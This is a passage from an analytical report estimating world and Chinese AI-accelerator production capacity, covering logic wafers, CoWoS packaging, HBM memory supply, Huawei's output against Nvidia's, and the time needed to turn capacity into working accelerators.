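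In May 2026 CNAS considered logic wafers and memory the tightest inputs and cited SemiAnalysis's description of packaging as "tight but easing". Packaging looked worse again two months later, when TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company's CoWoS packaging was still extremely tight (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Memory makers are also sold out, so it is hard to say which input is now scarcest worldwide.

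The bottleneck can also differ between companies, because they sign contracts for each input separately. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million accelerators to three million, reportedly because Google had not secured enough CoWoS packaging capacity. Bottlenecks could differ between countries too. A country with plenty of packaging capacity but no memory suppliers would be limited by memory, even if another input limits production worldwide.

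According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the capacity that the four designers didn't use includes other companies' purchases, stockpiles and errors in the estimates as well as idle production lines, so it shouldn't all be counted as spare. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, more than a third of the world's HBM did not go to the four designers. Much of it probably went to Chinese companies, which were stockpiling memory before the export controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated seven million stacks in December.

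### A reserve that needs memory

Logic has far more room for a switch to AI, because the four designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's other estimates are 7.1% for 2024 and about 10% for 2025 in its methodology, and 12% for 2025 in an earlier analysis. The earlier analysis allowed more time between fabrication and sale, so it compared the same accelerators with an earlier, smaller supply of wafers. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than all four designers combined.

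A rough calculation with Epoch AI's figures for 2025 shows how little a government would gain by switching fabs to AI dies alone. Suppose the whole world had made only accelerators like the B300, with two 800 mm² dies, a 70% yield and 288 gigabytes of memory:

| Input | World supply in 2025 | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 3.8 million wafers | 87 million accelerators |
| CoWoS packaging | 640,000 wafers | 9 million accelerators |
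| HBM | $35 billion, or about 2.3 billion gigabytes at $15 each | 8 million accelerators |

The world could have made about 8 million of these accelerators, leaving more than 90% of the logic dies in storage. The price of memory and the yield are uncertain, but the surplus of dies is too large for that to matter much. Even a logic yield of 12% would have provided enough dies for 15 million accelerators. Logic capacity is therefore a large reserve, but a country can use it only as fast as it can obtain enough memory and packaging.

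A limited supply of memory can equip more accelerators if each one contains less. Nvidia is reportedly considering this for Rubin Ultra, a future model that might have as little as 192 gigabytes instead of the terabyte in earlier reports. Older designs can also use less memory per H100-equivalent. A B300 has 288 gigabytes and counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents, which is about 115 gigabytes for each, while the H100 itself has 80. A country short of memory could get about 40% more H100-equivalents from the same number of gigabytes by returning to the older ratio. Its accelerators would be slower on work that depends on memory, but a count in H100-equivalents would not show this.

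Memory makers could also convert more of their ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. According to CNAS, a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so each gigabyte gained for AI means three or four fewer for phones, computers and servers. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025 as AI demand strained the industry. Companies have reason to be cautious about converting more lines, but a government that saw itself in a race might accept the loss of ordinary DRAM.

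A count of packaging capacity that covered only TSMC would miss other suppliers. According to TrendForce, outside contractors were expected to add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month of similar capacity in 2026.

### World capacity in late 2026

TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines would reach 180,000 wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, and its 2-nanometre lines nearly 100,000 by the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimates imply another 190,000 or so for the 5-nanometre family in late 2025. If that figure has held steady, TSMC can process roughly 470,000 leading-edge wafers a month, and the world perhaps 520,000. Neither total includes the 7-nanometre class, which is still good enough for some competitive accelerators.

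Estimates of CoWoS capacity vary more. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at TSMC, while TrendForce gives 120,000–140,000. The investment bank Mizuho raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). The highest of these TSMC estimates is more than 50% above the lowest. TrendForce puts the industry's total, including outside contractors, at close to 200,000. TSMC may reach that level by itself in 2027, according to market talk reported by Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

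More packaging wafers will not necessarily mean more accelerators. TSMC plans to increase the maximum size of a package about two and a half times between 2026 and 2028, so that each can hold more logic and memory. Fewer of these larger packages will fit on a wafer. If most designers adopted the largest size, TSMC could double its packaging capacity in wafers and still package fewer accelerators than before, although each would be much more powerful.

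Epoch AI's latest estimate of HBM sales is $11.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, more than four times as much as at the start of 2024. At $15 a gigabyte, that is about 250 million gigabytes a month, enough for some 860,000 accelerators like the B300. Capacity figures for memory makers usually refer to an earlier step, making the vertical connections that run through the stacked dies. According to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025), SK hynix had the most capacity at this step, with 150,000, presumably in wafers a month. By itself, such a figure is a poor measure of usable memory because, as TrendForce noted, supply also depended on yields and on whether the stacks passed customers' certification tests.

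### What wafer starts leave out

Wafer starts, the most common way to compare countries' chip industries, are badly suited to counting accelerators, as the yield formula shows. The table below assumes 1,000 wafer starts a month, two dies per package and enough memory and packaging for all of them. Its higher defect rate comes from Epoch AI's phone-chip example, and its lower one gives a 70% yield on an 800 mm² die.

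| Die area | Defects per cm² | Yield | Accelerators per year | Total working silicon (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mm² | 0.045 | 70% | 270,000 | 100 |
| 800 mm² | 0.26 | 12% | 47,000 | 17 |
| 400 mm² | 0.045 | 84% | 720,000 | 132 |
| 400 mm² | 0.26 | 35% | 300,000 | 55 |

The number of accelerators varies 15-fold for the same number of wafer starts. Some of that variation is misleading, because an accelerator with two small dies does less than one with two large dies. The last column corrects for this by comparing the total area of working silicon, which still varies nearly eightfold.

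The table also shows that a designer can partly make up for a weak fab by using smaller dies. At the higher defect rate, halving the die size more than triples the amount of working silicon. Huawei seems to have taken this approach when it moved from two dies of about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. An estimate of Huawei's chip output that combined the old die size with current wafer starts would be much too low.

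The computing power of a given area of working silicon depends on the manufacturing process and the chip's design. TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million transistors on each square millimetre, roughly twice as many as the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's main fab. Some accelerators also get more arithmetic out of a given number of transistors than others. The final step in counting capacity is therefore to multiply the number of accelerators by the H100-equivalents in each one.

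If each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, 1,000 wafer starts a month with a 70% yield would produce about 680,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is more than half of what all Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. With a 12% yield, the same wafers would produce fewer than 120,000. An inspector who knew the exact number of wafers but not the yield could not tell these two cases apart.

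## Estimates of China's production capacity

Estimates of how many accelerators China can make are far higher when based on logic wafers than when based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). One estimate of the wafer capacity of SMIC, China's main fab, implies enough logic dies for about 18 million of Huawei's Ascend 950 accelerators a year. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 in 2026.

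### Logic wafers

The larger number starts from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. If SMIC made only Ascend dies, they wrote, it could produce tens of millions a year.

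A wafer holds about 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main model of 2025, so 45,000 wafers a month hold 43 million dies a year. At the phone-chip defect rate from the previous section, fewer than 8 million of them would work. The Ascend 950 has smaller dies, so a larger share of them would work. At the same defect rate, 60,000 wafers a month would provide the logic for 18 million accelerators a year, with two dies each.

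Other estimates of China's logic capacity are much lower. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026. The investment bank UBS, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, estimated 30,000–50,000 a month for 2025, but that includes everything at 22/28 nanometres and below, so the figure for 7-nanometre lines alone must be lower. The estimates may differ partly because Nikkei describes output, while Patel and colleagues describe capacity.

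Even 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 6 million Ascend 950s if SMIC made nothing else, but SMIC also makes phone processors and dies for Huawei's competitors. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. That could be true even if memory is scarcer than SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues note that Huawei could free up wafers by making fewer phone processors, with little harm to the country, because Oppo and Xiaomi still get their phone processors from TSMC.

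In August 2025 TrendForce cited a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. TrendForce also reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. Together the three plants could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Hua Hong, China's second-largest chip manufacturer, can reportedly make 7-nanometre chips too, though heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

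The government's reported target is 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, and some of Nikkei's sources mention another 500,000 by 2030. That seems very ambitious compared with the forecast in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced nodes by 2035.

### Domestic memory

Chinese negotiators seem to agree that logic chips aren't the main problem. According to Patel and colleagues, they asked the United States in the 2025 trade talks to relax its controls on HBM, but not for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

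Nearly all of China's domestically made HBM is expected to come from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 but used only about 5,000 of them for HBM. They expect it to use 30,000 a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

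Epoch AI uses these wafer figures to calculate how many accelerators Huawei could equip with HBM. It treats each figure as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of the year and assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. An accelerator finished in December 2026 therefore uses memory from a wafer that CXMT started in July, when it was making less HBM. Together, these assumptions cut Huawei's estimated 2026 output by a factor of four, which is equivalent to counting about 90,000 wafers instead of 360,000 (30,000 a month for a year).

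Wang and colleagues model a yield of 35% for CXMT's HBM dies and 70% for stacking them, or about 25% overall. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output.

The accelerator that uses this memory is the Ascend 950DT. Huawei lists versions with 96 and 144 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes the smaller one for 2026, with four stacks of eight dies each, because CXMT is more likely to manage stacks of eight than of twelve. A rough version of the whole calculation looks like this:

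| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| HBM wafers that end up in accelerators finished in 2026 | 90,000 |
| About 520 dies per wafer | 47 million dies |
| 35% of the dies work | 16 million |
| Eight dies per stack | 2.1 million stacks |
| 70% of the stacks work | 1.4 million |
| Huawei gets 75% of these, plus XMC's output | 1.2 million |
| Four stacks per accelerator | 306,000 packages |
| 80% of the packages work | 245,000 accelerators |

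This is very close to Epoch AI's median of 240,000, although partly by luck. The number of dies per wafer assumes that each die is 11 millimetres square, and the yields may not exactly match those in Epoch AI's model.

The estimate for 2026, enough HBM for 240,000 accelerators, is also much lower than the annual capacity implied by the production rate at the end of the year. If CXMT reaches 30,000 HBM wafers a month in December 2026 and stays there, the same arithmetic gives almost a million 950DTs a year. Two negotiators could therefore use the same forecast to argue for annual figures that differ by a factor of four.

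Patel and colleagues had reached a similar figure a year earlier, but for a different chip. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 accelerators, compared with more than 5 million if HBM were not a constraint. They were counting 910Cs, which need eight stacks each. The same memory would equip 500,000–600,000 of the 950DTs, which need four, so the two estimates agree less closely than they seem to. They are also hardly independent, since Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for its wafer figures.

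### Stockpiles and total output

Huawei will make far more than 240,000 accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei itself expects to ship. Most of them use other memory:

| Model | Memory | Accelerators | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
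| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total production at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. By these estimates, Huawei makes about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power. At the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, that share would be 6%.

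About 40% of Huawei's computing power in that table depends on foreign HBM. Most of this memory comes from the stockpile that Chinese companies built before US export controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimates how many memory stacks Huawei has left by subtracting those it has already used. If Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, it started with 10.4 million stacks. It then made about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Assuming a packaging yield of 80%, these chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026. Including memory suspected to have been smuggled in 2025 raises the figure to 430,000, but Epoch AI calls that part highly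 speculative. It infers the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and converts the excess into memory at $15 a gigabyte.

Huawei also had a stockpile of logic dies. Patel and colleagues say it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and that its output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. In September 2025 they expected the stockpile to run out within nine months. By then SMIC had enough capacity to replace the TSMC dies, but CXMT was far from able to replace Samsung.

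A stockpile of components can be turned into accelerators only once. In the bicycle example, Brook would be fitting imported wheels from a shed it can't refill, so its output would be a poor guide to how many bicycles it could make the following year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile to run out by the end of 2026. An estimate of China's capacity based on Huawei's 2025 output, about 800,000 accelerators, would largely measure Samsung's and TSMC's capacity. An agreement would still have to count stored memory stacks, since a country with dies and packaging lines can turn them into accelerators without making more memory.

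### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

With only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million. That keeps Huawei at about 1% of Nvidia's output even though its memory supply grows quickly. The explanation is in how Epoch AI breaks down the gap:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

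In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as CXMT and XMC can supply to Huawei, and its accelerators get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's do, so the total gap in computing power is almost 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11-fold, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to about ninefold as Nvidia moves to faster accelerators, so the total gap is still about 100-fold.

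Huawei would therefore have 9% of Nvidia's usable memory and 1% of its computing power in 2028. More memory alone would not close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

The forecast for 2028 is fairly sensitive to how much memory Nvidia plans to put in each Rubin Ultra accelerator. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but earlier reports said one terabyte. If the earlier figure were right, Nvidia would get much less computing power from each gigabyte and could make fewer accelerators, so Huawei's share would be higher. Epoch AI says the gap between the two companies is more than 20-fold even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

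Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by then, and some put China's total at 1.4 million wafers a month. Epoch AI assumes 2 million, with 30% used for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Huawei's output would be a smaller share of Nvidia's 2030 output if Nvidia kept growing after 2028.

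The scenario depends on the Ascend 980, an accelerator whose specifications Huawei has not published. The scenario's 12–18 million H100-equivalents would be between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's output in 2026, and at least ten times what Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's assumptions, China could remain far behind and still be adding accelerators at a rate that would have made it a leading producer a few years earlier.

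### Reasons to expect more

CXMT could make much more HBM by converting some of its DRAM capacity. Wang and colleagues expect it to reach about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026, more than ten times its expected HBM production. If it switched half of those wafers to HBM at today's yields, it could make about 34 million stacks a year. Patel and colleagues also wrote that China could easily make tens of millions of stacks with less than half its wafer capacity. If every stack went into 950DTs, 34 million stacks would be enough for 6.7 million accelerators by the method in the table above. That is equivalent to 3.4 million H100s, or about 15% of Nvidia's output in 2026.

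The disagreement over SMIC would start to matter at that scale, because those accelerators would need about 28,000 logic wafers a month. SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC is twice that, but if Nikkei's is right, China would run out of logic wafers first.

CXMT can't switch its lines to HBM without extra equipment to drill connections through the dies and stack them. As of September 2025 it had not installed enough of this equipment, though Patel and colleagues thought it eventually would. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and Japanese suppliers could still sell it equipment for the vertical connections. Older stacking machines would be slower but add little cost, and Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu were building capacity for these steps.

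Money is no longer much of an obstacle for CXMT either. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025, and its operating margin was about 70%. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that these profits give the company more resources to expand into HBM. SemiAnalysis has also come to expect faster expansion. In September 2025 it expected CXMT to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030, and by June 2026 it expected 500,000 by the end of 2028.

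However, the same shortage gives CXMT a good reason to delay HBM. Ordinary DRAM needs fewer wafers per gigabyte and currently earns a higher margin. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing sets out how it would spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) and does not mention HBM. The Chinese government could override these commercial incentives, since state investors hold well over 30% of the company. But Wang and colleagues already assume some government pressure in their forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month, so production would exceed their forecast only if that pressure were stronger than they expect.

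Huawei has also found a way to make accelerators without HBM. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and predicted that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. That looks roughly right for accelerators with HBM, of which Epoch AI expects 750,000. The other half of Huawei's output is the 950PR, which uses slower memory and is designed for "prefill", the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt before generating a response. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth, so slower memory matters less.

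Huawei could therefore make more from Chinese components than Epoch AI's 1% suggests. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, domestic memory of all kinds is enough for nearly a million accelerators in 2026, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over 2% of Nvidia's output, compared with about 0.5% for domestic HBM alone. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published roadmap of more accelerators like the 950PR before 2030, but Huawei could add some if the memory shortage continued.

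Besides Huawei, the Chinese companies Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design accelerators. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MetaX has been mass-producing its C600 on an entirely domestic process since May. Epoch AI's shares imply that China's total HBM supply is about 30% larger than Huawei's part in 2026 and nearly 50% larger in 2028. A comparison of countries should include the supply from these other Chinese companies, as well as Google, Amazon and AMD on the American side.

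Measuring memory bandwidth instead of computing power makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI estimates that, with domestic HBM alone, Huawei's bandwidth output will be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. The 2028 estimate is three times the equivalent figure for computing power. Counting all the accelerators Huawei is making in 2026, including those with foreign or slower memory, raises that year's figure to only 5–6%. Bandwidth may be the more relevant measure for a country that mainly wants to run trained models.

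### Reports from late 2026

In the second half of 2026, CXMT began making HBM3E, which is more advanced than the HBM3 it had been struggling with. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported production in small quantities at the end of August. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard's *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports*, CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, and Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were already testing the memory.

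A less encouraging Reuters report in late October, relayed by ServerNews in *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026), said that CXMT would start producing HBM3E within two months, even though only 20–30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed about as well as SK hynix's older HBM3. CXMT had sent customers a second version, modified to improve the yield. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, takes the decision to go ahead as a sign of how short of memory China is. The price increases of 20–50% that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had made by September were another sign of the shortage.

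The two reports are probably compatible, if the first describes samples and the second describes production for sale. The yield is a little better than SemiAnalysis had expected. Its 25% estimate was for HBM3, and it expected a lower yield for HBM3E, at least in stacks of twelve. If CXMT could match SK hynix's 70% yield, it would get nearly three times as many stacks from the same wafers.

Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* had already reported that CXMT's HBM3 was delayed until the second half of 2026. On 25 November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. For Huawei to finish Epoch AI's 240,000 accelerators by December, CXMT and XMC would need to supply about 1.2 million good stacks in time. If Downing is right, even this low estimate is probably too high for 2026. However,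 Huawei was shipping accelerators with what it calls its own HBM, and nobody had identified who made it. XMC is a possible supplier, but its output is even less certain than CXMT's, and the one-tenth in Epoch AI's model is an assumption.

Huawei, by contrast, has brought its schedule forward. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reports that Huawei's September 2025 roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for the last quarter of 2027. Ma reports that a year later Huawei said the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, so the earlier date could raise its computing power in 2027. Epoch AI's study still dates Huawei's 960 systems to the end of that year. But a new design doesn't increase the supply of HBM. The earlier date suggests that Huawei expects to have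 some HBM for the chip, though "ready" could mean anything from a few thousand accelerators to hundreds of thousands.

### What would settle the dispute

Taking apart a few 950DTs would help show who made their HBM. Analysts found TSMC logic and Korean HBM in the 910C this way. If the 950DT's stacks came from CXMT or XMC, China would have volume production of HBM that Downing and others had missed. If the stacks were Korean, Huawei would still depend on smuggling or on a larger stockpile than estimated.

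About 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM. If the company reaches 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027, HBM should become a visible part of its sales. A share that stayed near zero would be strong evidence against a fast expansion. Yield reports matter almost as much as wafer numbers, because yield determines how many of the chips on each wafer work.

The clearest test will be Huawei's output in 2027, when it should have no stockpile left. Assuming SemiAnalysis's wafer forecasts and unchanged yields, the calculation above gives roughly a million accelerators with 96 gigabytes of Chinese HBM each, or fewer if each has more memory. Much higher output would support the analysts who expect a faster expansion, unless the memory was smuggled. If CXMT's HBM production rises quickly but Huawei's output does not, SMIC's capacity is probably closer to Nikkei's 20,000 wafers a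 month than to SemiAnalysis's 60,000.

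## How long capacity takes to become working accelerators

*Conversion time* runs from the decision to use capacity to the moment an accelerator starts work. For an accelerator that a factory already makes, getting from a blank wafer to a running data centre takes an estimated eight months to a year, plus up to another year if the factory needs new equipment first. A factory that hasn't been built yet needs an estimated three to five years to reach full output.

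### One order from wafer to data centre

Even if TSMC starts the wafers on the day a cloud company orders accelerators that are already in production, the wafers must go through thousands of steps that deposit, print and etch the circuits layer by layer. For TSMC's 7-nanometre class, this takes 90–100 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Newer processes have more steps and take longer. When TSMC delayed the start of 3-nanometre production by three to four months, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments* forecast that shipments would slip by about six months.

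A memory maker such as SK hynix produces the HBM in the meantime. TrendForce (2024) found that this takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, one and a half to two months longer than ordinary DRAM. HBM takes longer because its dies need vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and then have to be stacked. Since memory takes about twice as long as logic, designers have to order it first. By March 2024, buyers had placed most of that year's HBM orders, generally without the option to cancel.

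TSMC then joins the dies and memory using its CoWoS packaging, the mature version of which takes 30–60 days. Contractors build the accelerators into servers, and the cloud company installs the servers and connects them to power, cooling and a network. Published figures for these last steps are rare. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's Horinger campus assumed about four months between the sale of an accelerator and the opening of the building that housed it. The table applies that assumption to both supply chains.

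| Step | TSMC | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the logic wafer | 3 months or more | 6 months |
| Making the HBM, at the same time | more than 6 months | unknown, probably no faster |
| Packaging and testing | 1–2 months | 2 months |
| Server assembly and installation | about 4 months | about 4 months |
| Total with HBM in stock | 8–9 months | 12 months |
| Total with newly made HBM | 11–12 months or more | 12 months or more |

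### Why estimates range from three months to eight

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend. TSMC takes four to five months, including packaging, so SMIC takes a little less than twice as long. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* compares SMIC's eight months with about three at TSMC, which makes SMIC look almost three times as slow, but three months is roughly what TSMC needs for the wafer alone.

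Nobody outside SMIC seems to know exactly why its production cycle takes so long. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it must print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment. That can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also used the older equipment and was much quicker. Tom's Hardware suggests that SMIC may have fewer of the better machines, or that its fab may be less efficient overall. If wafers are waiting for a few machines, SMIC could shorten the cycle by buying more. The eight-month estimate fits Huawei's schedule reasonably well. The Ascend 950PR went into mass production in the first quarter of 2026, and Huawei expected full-scale shipments in the second half.

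In its forecast of Huawei's output, Epoch AI allows five months from memory wafer to finished accelerator, which looks short. TrendForce estimates that HBM alone takes more than six months for experienced manufacturers, and CXMT is a newcomer. The difference matters while production is growing fast. If CXMT's HBM production rises in a straight line from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, a lag of eight months instead of five reduces the number of wafers that become accelerators that year by roughly a third or more.

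### Finishing what factories have already started

The fastest way to get accelerators is to finish those already in production. A rule from queueing theory, known as Little's law, gives their number:

accelerators in progress = accelerators finished per month × months each one takes

Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, or about 490,000 a month. If each takes four and a half months from wafer to package, about 2.2 million are in progress at any time. Huawei makes only 1.5 million a year, but at eight months each it has about a million in progress. That is two-thirds of its annual output, compared with three-eighths for Nvidia.

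A ban on new wafer starts would therefore leave more than three million accelerators on their way to these two companies. A state that wants to expand gains less from the pipeline, because those accelerators were coming anyway. It could ask its fabs to rush the wafers for AI chips, but the other wafers would then wait longer.

A country whose firms have stockpiled dies and HBM stacks, as Huawei had in 2025, only needs to package them, so it can have finished accelerators within a month or two. How quickly it can use up the stockpile depends on its packaging capacity. At about 14 packages per wafer, a million accelerators the size of Nvidia's Blackwell would need some 70,000 packaging wafers, which is less than a month of TSMC's current capacity. A country with small packaging lines would take much longer.

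Accelerators in storage are quicker still. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong need only permission, servers and a building with power.

### Switching from phones to accelerators

TSMC makes phone and PC chips on the same kinds of production lines as accelerators. A fab prints each layer of a chip by shining light through or off a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and every chip design has its own set of masks. If TSMC already makes an accelerator on the same process as a phone chip, it can switch production from the phone chip to the accelerator mostly by loading different masks, and the first extra accelerator wafers come out after the usual three months or so.

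Turning capacity into working accelerators takes much longer if no version of the accelerator exists for that manufacturing process. The designer then has to adapt the layout, order new masks, run test wafers and check that the chips are reliable. Moving to another manufacturer is even harder. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that going from test chips to full production takes about five years. He was arguing against TSMC's competitors, so the figure may be high.

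Converting a line between neighbouring processes is much easier. A 3-nanometre line reuses 85–90% of the tools from a 5-nanometre line, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, and TSMC has been converting some of its 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre. At Fab 15B in central Taiwan, the company is putting 3-nanometre equipment into existing clean rooms. Global Semi Research reports that TSMC aims to add 25,000 wafers a month there within a year, using existing staff.

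One conversion project in one fab, producing 25,000 wafers a month, would provide the logic for nearly 7 million accelerators a year, assuming two 800 mm² dies per accelerator and a 70% yield. That is more than Nvidia's output in 2026.

Other customers have already booked much of this capacity. CNAS reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre lines have no free capacity through 2028 and that TSMC reportedly refused Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for more. TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case demand for AI falls.

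Still, companies do move capacity around. By September 2026 Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, was getting a larger share of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, according to Chen. When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin. The H200 and Vera Rubin use different manufacturing processes, so much of the capacity Nvidia moved was probably packaging.

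### Why memory and packaging hold back the switch

A government could override contracts for phone chips to make more accelerator dies, but those dies would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If the four large American designers had taken all the world's HBM in late 2025, they could have made only about 3% more accelerators with the same amount of memory in each.

Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but this requires machines for making through-silicon vias (TSVs), which SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* identifies as the main bottleneck. A TrendForce forecast reported by TechPowerUp put delivery and testing of the equipment at 9 to 12 months. Turning the new line's first wafers into HBM then takes more than six months, and packaging takes another month or two. The first additional accelerators would appear at least 16 months, and perhaps 20, after the decision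 to convert a line.

A new memory product faces further delays. Customers test HBM before they buy it in volume, and TrendForce's *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA’s HBM3e Verification by 1Q24* (2023) estimated that this takes two quarters. SK hynix took seven months to go from samples of HBM3E to mass production, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples*. Yields also start low, and DRAMeXchange reports that manufacturers needed at least two quarters of practice to stabilize their yields for HBM3 and the eight-die version of HBM3E.

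These periods can overlap. A firm adding a second line for a product its customers have already approved can probably skip much of the testing, but CXMT has to go through all of it.

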